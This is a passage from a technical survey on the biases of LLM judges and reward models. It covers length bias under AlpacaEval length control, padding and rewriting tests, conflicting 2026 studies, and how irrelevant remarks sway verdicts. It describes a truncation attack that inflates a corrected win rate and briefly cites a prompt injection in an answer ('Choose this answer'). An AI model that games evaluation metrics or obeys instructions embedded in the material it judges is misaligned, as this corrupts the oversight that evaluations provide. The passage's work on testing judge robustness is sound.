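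The researchers demonstrated this problem with an attack on their own method. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The truncated answers lost, and the regression attributed the losses to their length. The correction therefore raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. They then added a penalty that keeps $\phi_{m,b}$ small, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model first and to length second. This lowered the corrected win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate. Few developers would cut off their model's answers, but a model that writes little when it can't answer well could cause a milder version of the same error.

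The method assumes that equal length is the right basis for comparison, even when a model's answers are longer because they contain more information. It also assumes that a single coefficient per model describes the effect of length on every instruction, from a yes-or-no question to a request for a travel guide.

A third assumption, which statisticians call positivity, is that each model gives both long and short answers. If a model's answers are always much longer than the baseline's, the data contain no comparisons at equal length and the corrected win rate is an extrapolation. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval does not check whether this assumption holds, and suggests prompting such a model for shorter or longer answers to get the missing comparisons.

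Later work found that developers can still influence the score by changing the length of a model's answers. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) describes a version of Llama 3 8B trained to obey length limits. Its length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29% when only the requested length changed. This variation is large enough to change a model's place on a leaderboard, though not all of it is a fault in the method, since an answer can be too short or too long for its question.

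A simpler correction averages the model's win rate on pairs where its answer is longer and its win rate on pairs where its answer is shorter. In the AlpacaEval researchers' tests, it did worse than the regression on every measure. Its correlation with Arena was 0.95, the spread between prompts was 15%, and the truncation attack raised the win rate by 40.8 points. If a model's answers are nearly always shorter than the baseline's, the few longer ones determine half of its score.

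### Length matching

A tester can also make the answers equally long in reality, and then see how much of the preference for longer ones is left:

$$\Delta S = S_{\text{free}} - S_{\text{matched}},$$

where $S_{\text{free}}$ is the share won by the longer answer at its natural length and $S_{\text{matched}}$ the share once all answers have nearly the same length.

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* is the most thorough recent example. The researchers collected 200 articles that the Guardian's science section published between July and October 2025. They had four open models (GPT-OSS-120b, Kimi K2, Qwen3-235B and GLM-4.5-Air) summarise each article in a tenth of its length. This gave six pairs of summaries per article, or 1,200 in total. Four judges (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-OSS-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1) each saw every pair in both orders and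 had to name a winner, for 2,400 verdicts per judge.

Asking the models for a certain length did not work well. GPT-OSS-120b's first drafts were within 10% of the target 60% of the time, and GLM-4.5-Air's only 7% of the time. Most of the drafts that missed were too short. So a program counted the words and reported how far off the draft was, and the model tried again. After five failed attempts, the model started afresh with a lower stated limit. Of the 800 final summaries, 796 were within 10% of their target, and the other four were within 17%.

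| | First drafts | Matched lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Decided pairs won by the longer summary | 74% | 57% |
| Average length of winner minus loser | 13–14 words | about 1 word |
| Correlation between length difference and verdict | 0.25 | 0.16 |

The drop $\Delta S$ is 17 points. After matching, the four judges ranged only from 54.7% to 59.1%. The researchers conclude that the remaining preferences have more to do with content than with verbosity.

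That is plausible, but the matching was looser than the one-word average difference suggests, because pairs won by the longer summary and pairs won by the shorter one largely cancel out in the average. With a target of 100 words, one summary could have 92 words and the other 108, which leaves room for an extra fact. The correlation between length and verdict also fell by only about a third.

Position bias also complicates the comparison because it pulls $S$ towards 50%. With matched lengths, the judges picked the same slot in both orders for 24% to 53% of the pairs, depending on the judge and on whether the article came before or after the summaries. Each such pair gives one win to the longer summary and one to the shorter. If a judge went by position in 40% of pairs, an overall $S$ of 57% would mean that the longer summary won about 62% of the rest. Some of the fall from 74% may therefore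 have happened because the judges found the matched summaries harder to tell apart and relied more on position.

Rewriting texts to match their lengths can also change their quality. The number of times a summary was rewritten was almost unrelated to the judges' preferences (average correlation 0.03), so the rewriting itself probably did not decide many verdicts. However, the program checked only the word count, not whether the rewritten summaries kept the facts. The study also had no human raters, so we can't know whether the judges picked better summaries after matching than before.

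Testers can control for length without rewriting answers by keeping only pairs that already have similar lengths. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* used this method to test whether length explains why judges prefer answers that look informative, meaning those that add explanations, context or examples to a minimal reply. GPT-4o first marked the more informative answer in each pair without seeing the image. Then, judging with the image, it agreed with the human annotators 85.3% of the time when they had preferred the more informative answer and 26.3% of the time when they had preferred the less informative one, a gap of 59.0 points. Among pairs of similar length, the gap was still 44.6 points. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, keeping only these pairs reduced the gap only from 40.6 to 33.7 points.

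An answer can mislead a judge with confident extra detail even when it is no longer than the other answer. A judge that does well on length-matched pairs, including those in AdapAlpaca, may still be misled this way.

### Controlled edits

The most direct test is to change the length of one answer and see what happens to the verdict. In one version, the judge compares an answer with a longer version of itself. The five-judge test of this kind in the last section, which comes from Soumik's *Judging the Judges* (2026), used a signed score:

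$$B = P(\text{judge prefers the longer}) - P(\text{judge prefers the shorter}).$$

Unlike $S$, this score counts ties in the total, so a judge that always declares a tie scores zero. But the score does not show how many ties there were. Claude's $-0.12$ on 50 pairs means the shorter version won six more pairs than the longer one. That could easily be chance if the result was 28 to 22, but chance is unlikely if it was 6 to 0 with 44 ties.

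The calculation must also be based on which answer was longer, not which slot it was in. In Soumik's data, the longer version came first in 34 of the 50 pairs. His paper still includes the claim that all five judges preferred the shorter version, but in its final figures three clearly preferred the longer one. The claim looks like a leftover from an earlier analysis by slot.

In another version of the test, the tester takes a pair of different answers, pads the one that lost, and asks again. Some verdicts would have changed anyway, so the useful figure is the excess:

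$$E = P(\text{flip after padding}) - P(\text{flip after sending the same prompt again}).$$

Judges differ in how often they change a verdict when sent an identical prompt again. In the news-summary study, GPT-4o-mini changed about 2% of its verdicts and GPT-5-mini changed 11% to 13%. If padding changed 12% of verdicts, that would be evidence of bias in GPT-4o-mini but not in GPT-5-mini.

The judge in the invented example has an $S$ of 66% and an accuracy gap of zero. A tester pads the losing answer in all 100 pairs with repeated sentences, and the judge switches to the padded answer in 20 of them. Sending the original prompts again changes 4 verdicts. The excess is 16 percentage points, so the judge has a length bias that the accuracy gap did not show.

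This can happen if the questions with a short right answer were easier than the others. Without any length bias, the judge might have got 98% of those right and 82% of the others. A length bias that lowers the first figure by eight points and raises the second by eight would bring both to 90%. If padding had changed only 4 verdicts, the same number that changed when the prompts were sent again, the judge would have shown no bias in this test, and its $S$ would still have been 66%.

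The result of such a test depends on what the padding contains. *BabelJudge* (2026), a test of judges in several languages, uses a program to append repeated sentences to an answer, which requires no knowledge of the language. The repetition makes the answer strictly worse, so a judge that prefers the padded version has made a mistake. But a judge that passes this test may still have a subtler length bias, as GPT-4 did even though it passed the repeated-list test.

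Padding written by a language model reads more naturally but often adds information. One safeguard is to have people inspect the edits. Xu and colleagues showed graduate students in computer science 250 pairs of original and wordier answers, with three students rating each pair on whether the wordier answer kept the facts and was of comparable quality. This check can catch a rewrite that damages an answer, but it is less likely to catch small changes in grammar or tone that a human rater overlooks and an automatic judge rewards.

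### Rewriting twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, developed a way to subtract such side effects without identifying them. They have a model rewrite each answer twice, so that both texts in the comparison are rewrites.

One of their examples is a short answer from an internet forum about the history of shooting games, written mostly in lower case. The reward model ArmoRM gave it 0.117. The researchers asked GPT-4o to make the answer longer and change nothing else, but GPT-4o also tidied up the writing. The longer version scored 0.155, which suggests that the extra length raised the score by 0.038. They then had GPT-4o shorten the long version, which produced a text as short as the original but as tidy as the rewrite. This text scored 0.147. The long version scored only 0.007 higher, so about four fifths of the apparent length effect had come from the tidying.

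If $R$ is the reward and $\text{long}(\cdot)$ and $\text{short}(\cdot)$ are rewrites in the two directions, the usual estimate for an answer $y$ that starts out short is

$$R(\text{long}(y)) - R(y),$$

while the RATE estimate is

$$R(\text{long}(y)) - R(\text{short}(\text{long}(y))).$$

For an answer $y$ that starts out long, the measure is the difference in reward $R(\text{long}(\text{short}(y))) - R(\text{short}(y))$, where $R$ is the reward and $\text{short}$ and $\text{long}$ rewrite an answer to be shorter or longer. The average difference over all answers estimates the causal effect of length on the reward. The method extends to judges that compare two answers.

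The estimate is provably correct on average under two conditions. First, the side effects of a rewrite must not depend on its direction, so GPT-4o must be as likely to fix a typo when it shortens a text as when it lengthens one. Second, the side effects must add to the reward independently of length, so a fixed typo must be worth the same in a long answer as in a short one.

The researchers checked the method on cases where they knew the true effect. In one, they inserted typos only into film reviews that began with a vowel, which should have no effect on a reward model's scores. Comparing the original reviews still showed a false effect, and so did comparing each review with a single rewrite, because GPT-4o had removed the typos. Both false effects grew as the researchers added more typos, while the estimate from double rewriting stayed close to zero.

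Another check measured the effect of length on a classifier that only detects whether a review is positive. The reviews were selected so that positive ones were increasingly likely to be long. Comparing long and short reviews directly showed a growing effect of length. The single-rewrite estimate stayed near zero but drifted downwards, while the RATE estimate did not change.

On actual reward models, RATE found much smaller effects of length than the difference in average reward between long and short answers, which is the pointwise counterpart of $S$. Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias in reward models may be mostly an artefact of such comparisons. This is a good reason to distrust results from unedited answers, but it is less relevant to tests with mechanical padding, where no model has tidied the text.

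RATE cancels changes that the rewriter makes in both directions, such as corrected typos, but not changes that depend on the direction. This matters especially for length, because a rewriter tends to add information when it lengthens an answer and remove information when it shortens one. The estimated effect of length therefore includes the effect of the extra information on the judge's score. If the rewriter adds useful facts, a large effect may still reflect good judgement.

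The method can still change the conclusion about a claim of reduced bias. The Korean company NCSOFT trained a reward model to correct several biases of an earlier model, FsfairX, including its preference for length. In a plain comparison of long and short answers, the new model looked like a clear improvement. RATE showed a smaller improvement on length, and signs that the new model might have started to penalise complex answers.

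## Why recent studies of length bias disagree

Three studies published between March and June 2026 appear to contradict each other. Fein and colleagues found reward models that penalise length so heavily that they often prefer a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Soumik found that some judges favour padded answers and others avoid them. Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias in any of 21 judges, and advise developers who use a standard pairwise prompt to stop treating it as a main concern.

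The studies used different kinds of answers and calculated different quantities.

| | Fein and colleagues | Soumik | Norman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 5 reward models | 5 prompted models | 21 prompted models |
| Items | Maths questions, each with a wrong answer, a concise correct one and a padded correct one | 50 pairs of an answer and a lengthened version; 25 pairs of a complete and a cut-off answer | 2,391 pairs of unedited answers from MT-Bench, in both orders |
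| Prompt | None, only the question and answer | Minimal: give a verdict (A, B or tie) and reasons | One template for all judges, with built-in reasoning mostly off |
| Measure | Accuracy with the padded correct answer minus accuracy with the concise one | Share preferring the longer text minus share preferring the shorter | Correlation between length difference and verdict |
| Result | −25.0 to +34.2 points | −0.12 to +0.44 | 0.0004 to 0.0103 |

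### Opposite preferences on padded pairs

For Soumik's test, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote answers averaging 64 words and then longer versions averaging 178. The first three columns below show his signed score under three prompts. The last column shows how often the judge, under the minimal prompt, chose a complete answer over a cut-off one.

| Judge | Minimal prompt | Step by step | Combined | Chose the complete answer |
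|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

Soumik tested two prompts as ways of reducing bias. The step-by-step prompt makes the judge analyse both answers before it gives a verdict. The combined prompt also makes it score five criteria, including completeness, and asks for a verdict in both orders. Of the ten scores, only Claude's with the step-by-step prompt and Gemini 2.5 Pro's with the combined one moved closer to zero. GPT-4o went from no clear preference to favouring the longer text. Scoring completeness may reward elaboration, but the step-by-step prompt alone produced nearly all of GPT-4o's shift.

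The combined prompt also raised Claude's agreement with human votes on MT-Bench by 11.5 points. A change of prompt can therefore make a judge agree more with people while also making it favour longer answers more.

In 16 of the 50 pairs, however, the attempt to lengthen the answer failed and produced a text shorter than the original, so the longer text came second. Comparing Soumik's final scores with the older ones in his paper, which seem to be based on which slot a text was in, shows roughly how much these 16 pairs affect the scores.

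Let $u$ be the longer text's wins minus its losses in the other 34 pairs, and $v$ the same figure for the 16. Then

$$\text{score by length} = \frac{u+v}{50}, \qquad \text{score by slot} = \frac{u-v}{50}.$$

For Gemini 2.5 Pro the two scores are +0.40 and −0.24, which gives $u = 4$ and $v = 16$. The same calculation for the other judges gives:

| Judge | Net wins for the longer text, 34 pairs | Net wins for the longer text, 16 failed pairs |
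|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +6 | +16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +4 | +16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −3 | +15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −22 | +16 |

If this is right, most of the apparent preference for length comes from pairs in which judges chose the original over a failed rewrite, perhaps because the rewrite was worse. On the pairs with real padding, Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured the longer text only slightly, while Claude favoured the shorter text much more strongly than its score of −0.12 suggests. The calculation assumes that the judges' verdicts stayed the same between the two sets of scores. GPT-4o's verdicts changed (its ties on MT-Bench fell from 34 to 14), so the table omits it.

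### Almost no bias in 21 judges

Norman and colleagues also tested all five of Soumik's judges. The correlations were 0.0009 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.0011 for Llama, 0.0025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.0031 for GPT-4o and 0.0035 for Claude. Claude, which penalized longer texts most in Soumik's test, has the largest value of the five. The largest in the whole study is 0.0103, for GPT-4o-mini.

These values are suspiciously small. Each judge gave about 4,800 verdicts. Even if length had no influence, chance would typically produce correlations of around 0.014 in either direction, and roughly half of the 21 judges should have exceeded 0.01, but only one did. The judges saw the same pairs, so their results are not independent, but that hardly explains why nearly all of them are so close to zero.

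Even a judge with no length bias should show some correlation between length and score if the better answers in the set tend to be longer. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* reports an average correlation of about 0.25 on unedited drafts, with highly significant correlations for all four of its judges. The study by Norman and colleagues reports only 0.0103 and 0.0024 for two of those judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120b. The two studies used different texts, but the gap is very large.

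The way the two orders were combined might explain the reported values. Suppose answer X is 100 words longer than answer Y and a judge prefers X in both orders. When X comes first, the length difference is +100 and the verdict is "first". When X comes second, the difference should become −100 and the verdict is "second", so both verdicts count as evidence of a preference for length. But if the program keeps the original difference of +100 for the second order, the two verdicts cancel out, and a judge that always picked the longer answer would get a correlation of zero. It is unclear from the paper's definition of the measure which calculation its program used, so this is only a guess, but keeping the original difference would produce values of about the size reported.

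Even if the correlations were calculated correctly, they could hide a length bias or its direction. A correlation measures a straight-line trend, so it can be near zero for a judge that gives higher scores to moderately longer answers but lower scores to very long ones. It can also be near zero for a judge that favours long essays and short code. All 21 values are positive, possibly because the paper reports absolute values, as it does for position bias. If so, the figures don't show whether a judge favours long or short answers.

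Norman and colleagues warn against generalising beyond the one template and measure they used. Their result is too weak a reason for developers to stop checking new judges for length bias.

### Reward models that penalise length

Fein and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that length bias can reverse. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the wrong one. The gap is the padded figure minus the concise one. Skywork is a family of open reward models.

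| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Padded correct answer | Gap | Gap after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 | +0.8 |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 | −5.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 | −3.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 | −3.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 | −6.4 |

Padding the correct answer more than doubled the AllenAI model's error rate, from 18.8% to 43.8%.

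The researchers' fix changes how the model computes its reward, without retraining it. Before a reward model outputs a number, it represents the answer as a long list of numbers, $h$. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists over padded correct answers and over concise correct answers, and subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to length one, the result is a direction $p$ that roughly represents "padded rather than concise". They then removed the part of each answer's representation that lies along it:

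$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p.$$

In many reward models the reward is a weighted sum $w \cdot h$. The reward after the fix is then

$$w \cdot h' = w \cdot h - (p \cdot h)(w \cdot p).$$

The last factor, $w \cdot p$, is positive if the model rewards padding and negative if it penalises padding. The same operation therefore lowers the reward for padded answers in the first case and raises it in the second.

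The fix worked well for three of the newer models, but the improvement for Skywork-Llama 8B was not statistically significant. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a broader test, fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The fix also can't give a model an ability it lacks. When the correct answers were padded, DeBERTa's accuracy dropped from 83.7% to 46.6% once it could no longer use length to pick them.

The developers' selection of training data could plausibly have caused the reversal, but Fein and colleagues did not compare versions of the same model trained with and without that selection. Llama 3.1 8B, which wrote the padded answers, may also have introduced mistakes. Those mistakes are unlikely to be the main reason, since removing a single direction restored most of the lost accuracy in three models.

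### Opposite signs cancel

Averages can hide biases as large as these. Suppose two judges each compare 100 answers, each with a padded version of the same answer, and neither judge declares a tie.

| | Prefers the longer | Prefers the shorter | Signed score | Absolute score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge L | 70 | 30 | +0.40 | 0.40 |
| Judge S | 31 | 69 | −0.38 | 0.38 |
| Average | | | +0.01 | 0.39 |

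Length strongly affects both judges, but averaging their signed scores makes it look as if length doesn't matter. The five reward models are a real example, with an average gap of −4.8 points but an average absolute gap of 18.5 points.

Absolute values avoid the cancellation but lose the direction, which a developer needs to correct the bias. Training on more short winning answers will help Judge L but make Judge S worse. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* uses the size of its score to show how strongly length affects a judge and the sign to show the direction.

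The sign of a bias score also matters when a developer compares its own judge with a commercial one. A score of −0.30 is lower than +0.10, but it indicates a bias three times as large.

### Unedited and padded answers

Testing a single model on padded rather than unedited answers can change the sign of its measured length bias. Fein and colleagues also measured how rewards varied with length in unedited answers. The two middle columns below show correlations among 64 answers to the same question, averaged over questions. The last column pools answers to many different prompts from RewardBench 2.

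| Reward model | Gap on padded maths answers | Unedited maths answers | Unedited AlpacaEval answers | RewardBench 2, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 | +0.297 | +0.168 | +0.611 |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | −7.5 | +0.022 | +0.134 | +0.267 |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | −11.8 | −0.024 | +0.088 | +0.465 |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | −13.9 | −0.005 | +0.065 | +0.296 |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | −25.0 | +0.030 | −0.061 | +0.369 |

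Skywork-Qwen 8B penalises length, is neutral to it, or clearly favours it, depending on the column. These results are compatible because extra length in unedited answers often comes with extra content, which can offset a penalty for padding. Pooling answers across prompts adds another influence, because prompts that call for long answers may also tend to get good ones.

A correction can therefore succeed on one measure and fail on another. The fix shrank the AllenAI model's gap on padded answers from 25.0 to 6.4 points, but its pooled correlation rose from 0.369 to 0.441. An older method by Huang and colleagues estimates the overall relation between reward and length and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval questions, this reduced the average size of the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. But the average size of the correlation within questions rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and three of the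 five models switched from favouring longer answers to favouring shorter ones. The correlation within questions matters more to a developer who uses a reward model to pick the best of several answers to one prompt.

### Easy pairs and close pairs

Length also has less influence when one answer is clearly better. Say that the longer answer is better by $\Delta$ in the judge's eyes, and that length adds a bonus $\beta$. With the logistic function $\sigma$ from the AlpacaEval regression,

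$$P(\text{longer wins}) = \sigma(\Delta + \beta).$$

A judge with $\beta = 0.5$ picks the longer of two equally good answers 62% of the time instead of 50%. If the longer answer is much better, with $\Delta = 3$, the judge picks it 97% of the time instead of 95%. The same bias therefore changes far more verdicts when the answers are close in quality.

Soumik's pairs of complete and cut-off answers are easy to judge, since the complete answers averaged 485 words and the cut-off ones 182. His padded pairs are harder to judge, because both versions are meant to have the same content. A judge that is highly accurate on the cut-off pairs can therefore still prefer either longer or shorter answers on the padded ones.

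How hard a pair is depends on the judge. DeBERTa was at chance on the concise maths answers, so every pair was hard for it and length decided most of them. Norman and colleagues found a similar pattern in position bias. From MT-Bench to the harder JudgeBench, the share of verdicts that changed with the order of the answers rose from 7.7% to 25.3% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 12.7% to 38.0% for GPT-4o-mini. But for Claude Opus 4.6 it fell from 3.8% to 2.2%. They measured length bias only on MT-Bench, so their study can't show whether the weaker judges also rely more on length on harder questions.

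Text similarity is a poor guide to which pairs are close in quality. In the news-summary study, the average similarity was 0.876 for pairs on which a judge followed position and 0.868 for pairs on which it was consistent. A tester can instead use pairs with known differences in quality, or look at how often the judge gets each kind of pair wrong.

### Prompts and model generations

Soumik counted a tie as the correct verdict on padded pairs, but his minimal prompt did not tell the judges to ignore length. Claude may have chosen the shorter versions because it counted conciseness as a merit. CALM does tell judges to ignore length, so the same judge could look biased in Soumik's test and unbiased in CALM. Reward models take no such instructions, and how they treat padding depends entirely on their training.

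Changing the prompt can affect a judge's score about as much as changing the model. GPT-4o's score changed by 0.30 when Soumik asked it to reason step by step. With the minimal prompt, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash differed by 0.28. A developer who uses one prompt for their own judge and another for the commercial judge could mistake an effect of the prompt for a difference between the models.

The age of the models explains less of the disagreement than Norman and colleagues suggest. They suggest that sensitivity to length has fallen over the past two generations of models, because studies from 2023 reported much larger effects. But those studies used other measures, and the oldest of the 21 judges dates from April 2024. Effect sizes on different scales are also hard to compare. In the news-summary study, a correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variance in verdicts, yet the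 longer summary won 74% of decided pairs.

The models' age also can't explain why Soumik's results differ from those of Norman and colleagues, since both studies tested the same five models, including exactly the same version of Claude. Age may explain part of the contrast among the reward models, where DeBERTa, from 2023, favours padding and the four newer models penalise it. To show a change between generations, researchers need to give old and new judges the same test, as Lukassen and colleagues did later in 2026.

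## How irrelevant context sways a judge

A judge is distracted when material irrelevant to the quality of the answers changes its verdict. The idea comes from research on how models solve problems themselves. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added one irrelevant sentence to arithmetic word problems. For example, they might add a sentence about somebody else's rent to a problem about one person's bank balance. Models that had solved the original problems often failed on the longer versions, although the solution was the same.

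An irrelevant sentence can distract a model that is solving a problem. When a judge is comparing two answers, the sentence can also bias it towards one of them, so where the sentence appears matters.

### Where the material sits

Suppose the question is when a library closes on Fridays, and the judge has the library's notice as a source. According to the notice, it closes at six. Answer A is "At six" and answer B is "At eight". Someone could add irrelevant material in three places:

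| Place | Added text | What a good judge does |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's prompt | "Assistant A collects stamps." | Picks A as before |
| Inside an answer | Answer A becomes "At six. I collect stamps." | Marks A down a little, still picks it |
| The source | A notice that the swimming pool closes at eight | Uses the right notice and picks A |

An irrelevant remark in the prompt does not change either answer, so any systematic effect on the verdict is a mistake. An irrelevant sentence inside an answer makes that answer worse, because the user would have to read it. As with padding, the judge errs only if it penalises the addition so heavily that a wrong answer wins. An irrelevant passage in the source can make a wrong answer look right. For example, a judge that looks for matching words could find "eight" in the pool's notice and conclude that the source supports answer B.

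Good results with irrelevant material in one place are therefore weak evidence that a judge will ignore it elsewhere. A judge may have learned to disregard remarks about assistants but still use the wrong notice. Tests of pointwise scoring usually have to put the irrelevant material in the answer or the source, since the judge sees no "Assistant B" for a remark to refer to.

### Evidence and instructions

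Many tests also add remarks that would be informative if they were true, such as a claim that most people prefer answer B, a citation, or the name of a famous model. The difference is easiest to see in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(B \text{ better} \mid \text{cue})}{P(A \text{ better} \mid \text{cue})} = \frac{P(B \text{ better})}{P(A \text{ better})} \times \frac{P(\text{cue} \mid B \text{ better})}{P(\text{cue} \mid A \text{ better})}.$$

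For an irrelevant cue, the last fraction is 1, because assistants that collect stamps are no more likely to be right. If a majority really does prefer B, and majorities are right 70% of the time, the fraction is 7/3. A judge that was 60% sure of A should then be 61% sure of B, so changing the verdict is reasonable, but a judge that was 90% sure of A should still be 79% sure of it.

The majorities in bias tests are made up, so a judge that follows them is still wrong, but it is gullible rather than distracted. Lukassen and colleagues found signs that judges treat such claims as evidence. A claimed majority of 90% swayed all eight of their typed decision models more than one of 60% did. The two faults also occur separately. Two of the models, Perplexity Decider and Clef, changed 26 and 27 verdicts in 100, respectively, because of a claimed majority, beyond the changes from repetition. An irrelevant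 note did not count as a bias for any of the eight, under a rule that requires the effect to be clearly above 5 in 100.

A citation can make an answer more or less credible. In the same study, the typed decision models chose answers with invented citations less often, and some of those citations were implausible. The typical model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the citation was in the worse answer and fell to 41% when it was in the better one. A fake source is a reason to doubt an answer, so it is hard to say how much of this effect is bias.

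Whether a remark is irrelevant also depends on the question, as three remarks from tests illustrate. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues told the judge that one assistant volunteers at an animal shelter in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025). Lukassen and colleagues described an assistant as a software engineer to provide a neutral control for their notes about gender, religion and other identities. *The Silent Judge* (2025) labelled answers as dating from 1950 or 2025.

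| Remark about an answer | A question for which it is irrelevant | A question for which it is weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Its author volunteers at an animal shelter | What is 17 times 24? | How do I calm a frightened dog? |
| Its author is a software engineer | Which poem is more moving? | Why does this program crash? |
| It dates from 2025 rather than 1950 | Is this proof valid? | How do doctors treat stomach ulcers? |

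A remark added to every question will therefore be relevant to some of them. Lukassen and colleagues' questions, for instance, ranged from code to role play, so being a software engineer was a real qualification for some of them.

Instructions addressed to the judge are a third category. If an answer ends with "Choose this answer" and the judge complies, it has treated part of the material it was judging as an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Developers should test for it separately, because an attacker can keep rewriting the instruction until it works, whereas a remark about stamps isn't written to sway the judge.

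### Remarks about one candidate

In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that reason at length before answering are harder to distract. They compared two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model distilled from it, with three ordinary ones. They added a remark after the question in the prompt, such as "Answer B will go hiking this weekend". The remark referred to the right answer in one version of the test and to the wrong answer in another.

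The judges saw 100 pairs from each of four datasets of preferred and rejected answers. The effect was largest on the dataset Emerton-DPO, where the judges' accuracy was as follows:

| Judge | No remark | Remark about the right answer | Remark about the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70% | 40% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 56% | 89% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80% | 60% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 68% | 56% | 82% |
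| R1 distilled into Llama 70B (reasoning) | 78% | 74% | 71% |

Wang and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 lost 18% of its original accuracy, or 12 percentage points. They contrast this with changes of at most 4% on factual questions, but that figure is in percentage points, so the comparable figures are 12 points and at most 4 points.

When the remark was about the wrong answer, accuracy rose for every judge except the distilled model. This suggests that these judges tended to avoid whichever answer the remark mentioned, since confusion alone should have lowered accuracy in both versions. The gap between the last two columns captures this tendency better than the loss alone. It is 26 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 50 for DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary model from the same family. Llama 3.3 has a gap of 27 points, while the reasoning model built on it has almost none. On this dataset, then, the remark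 swayed the reasoning models less than their ordinary counterparts.

The size of the advantage is uncertain because the results are noisy. The paper reports accuracy without an added cue four times for each dataset, once for each bias it tests. On Emerton-DPO, these figures range from 67% to 73% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 66% to 80% for GPT-4o. A difference of a few points is therefore weak evidence. DeepSeek-R1's 12-point loss is probably real, but its losses of 5 or 6 points on the other three preference datasets could be partly chance.

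The factual questions came from maths, chemistry, history and psychology exams, with ten options each. DeepSeek-R1's largest change was 4 points, in history. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning models are more robust on facts, but the ordinary models were not affected much either. The average change across all five judges was at most 3 points in each subject. Irrelevant context may distract judges less on exam questions because they can work out the answer themselves instead of weighing two acceptable texts.

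A judge's choices can also change often while its average accuracy barely moves. On the chemistry questions, GPT-4o picked a different option about 60% of the time when the remark was added, but its accuracy moved by only 2 to 4 points. It was right on only 30% of these questions without the remark, so it may often have been guessing. Nobody reran the original prompts to measure how often its choices change without the remark, so we can't tell how many of these changes the remark caused.

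### Current judges

Lukassen and colleagues did measure this, using 439 questions from the same four preference datasets and one more. After they subtracted the changes from repetition, notes about an assistant's identity or profession changed only 3 or 4 verdicts in 100 for a typical typed decision model. In an earlier test they cite, two unrelated sentences around the question changed 4.6% of the decisions of Jev, one of these models.

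Repeating the prompt may also account for about half of the changes that Wang and colleagues saw in GPT-4o. In their test, GPT-4o changed about 10% of its verdicts, averaged over all four preference datasets. In Lukassen and colleagues' data, it changed almost 5% of its verdicts on such questions when given the same prompt again. If that rate also applies to Wang and colleagues' test, the remark itself changed about 5% of the verdicts. In that case, the large losses on Emerton-DPO are the exception, and a stray remark is unlikely to lower a typical judge's accuracy by 20 points.

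Even a few changed verdicts in 100 can matter if they all go the same way. Two equally good chatbots would each win 50 of 100 comparisons with each other. If irrelevant notes appeared beside only one of them and turned 5 of its wins into losses, it would lose 45 to 55. In practice, such notes could come from a user profile or a log entry that a developer's program leaves in the judge's prompt.

### Judging with and without thinking

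To isolate the effect of reasoning, Jayarao and colleagues had a single small open model, Qwen 3 4B, judge 1,000 items from RewardBench with its "thinking" mode off and on. The table shows how often the model kept its verdict after an edit.

| Edit | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant note about one assistant | 89.2% | 93.8% |
| Claim that 90% of people prefer one answer | 86.6% | 91.8% |
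| Padding in the worse answer | 73.9% | 83.5% |

With thinking on, the irrelevant note changed 6.2% of verdicts instead of 10.8%, and padding changed 16.5% instead of 26.1%. Thinking roughly doubled the computation, which is a modest increase for this improvement.

However, part of the improvement may have nothing to do with distraction. The model's outputs were partly random, and Jayarao and colleagues didn't check how often its verdict changed when it was given the same prompt again. In thinking mode, the note about the animal shelter, a famous model's name and a note about an assistant's identity each changed between 6% and 7% of verdicts. If many of these changes were ordinary inconsistency, we would expect such different cues to give similar figures. Padding changed more verdicts than these cues did, so the evidence that it affected the model is stronger.

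Thinking raised the judge's consistency under the irrelevant note from 84.4% to 96.6% on reasoning questions and from 84.1% to 89.1% on difficult chat questions, but by less than one point on ordinary chat and safety questions. It also raised the judge's accuracy most on reasoning and difficult chat questions. A plausible explanation is that a judge that has worked out which answer is right is less easily swayed by anything else.

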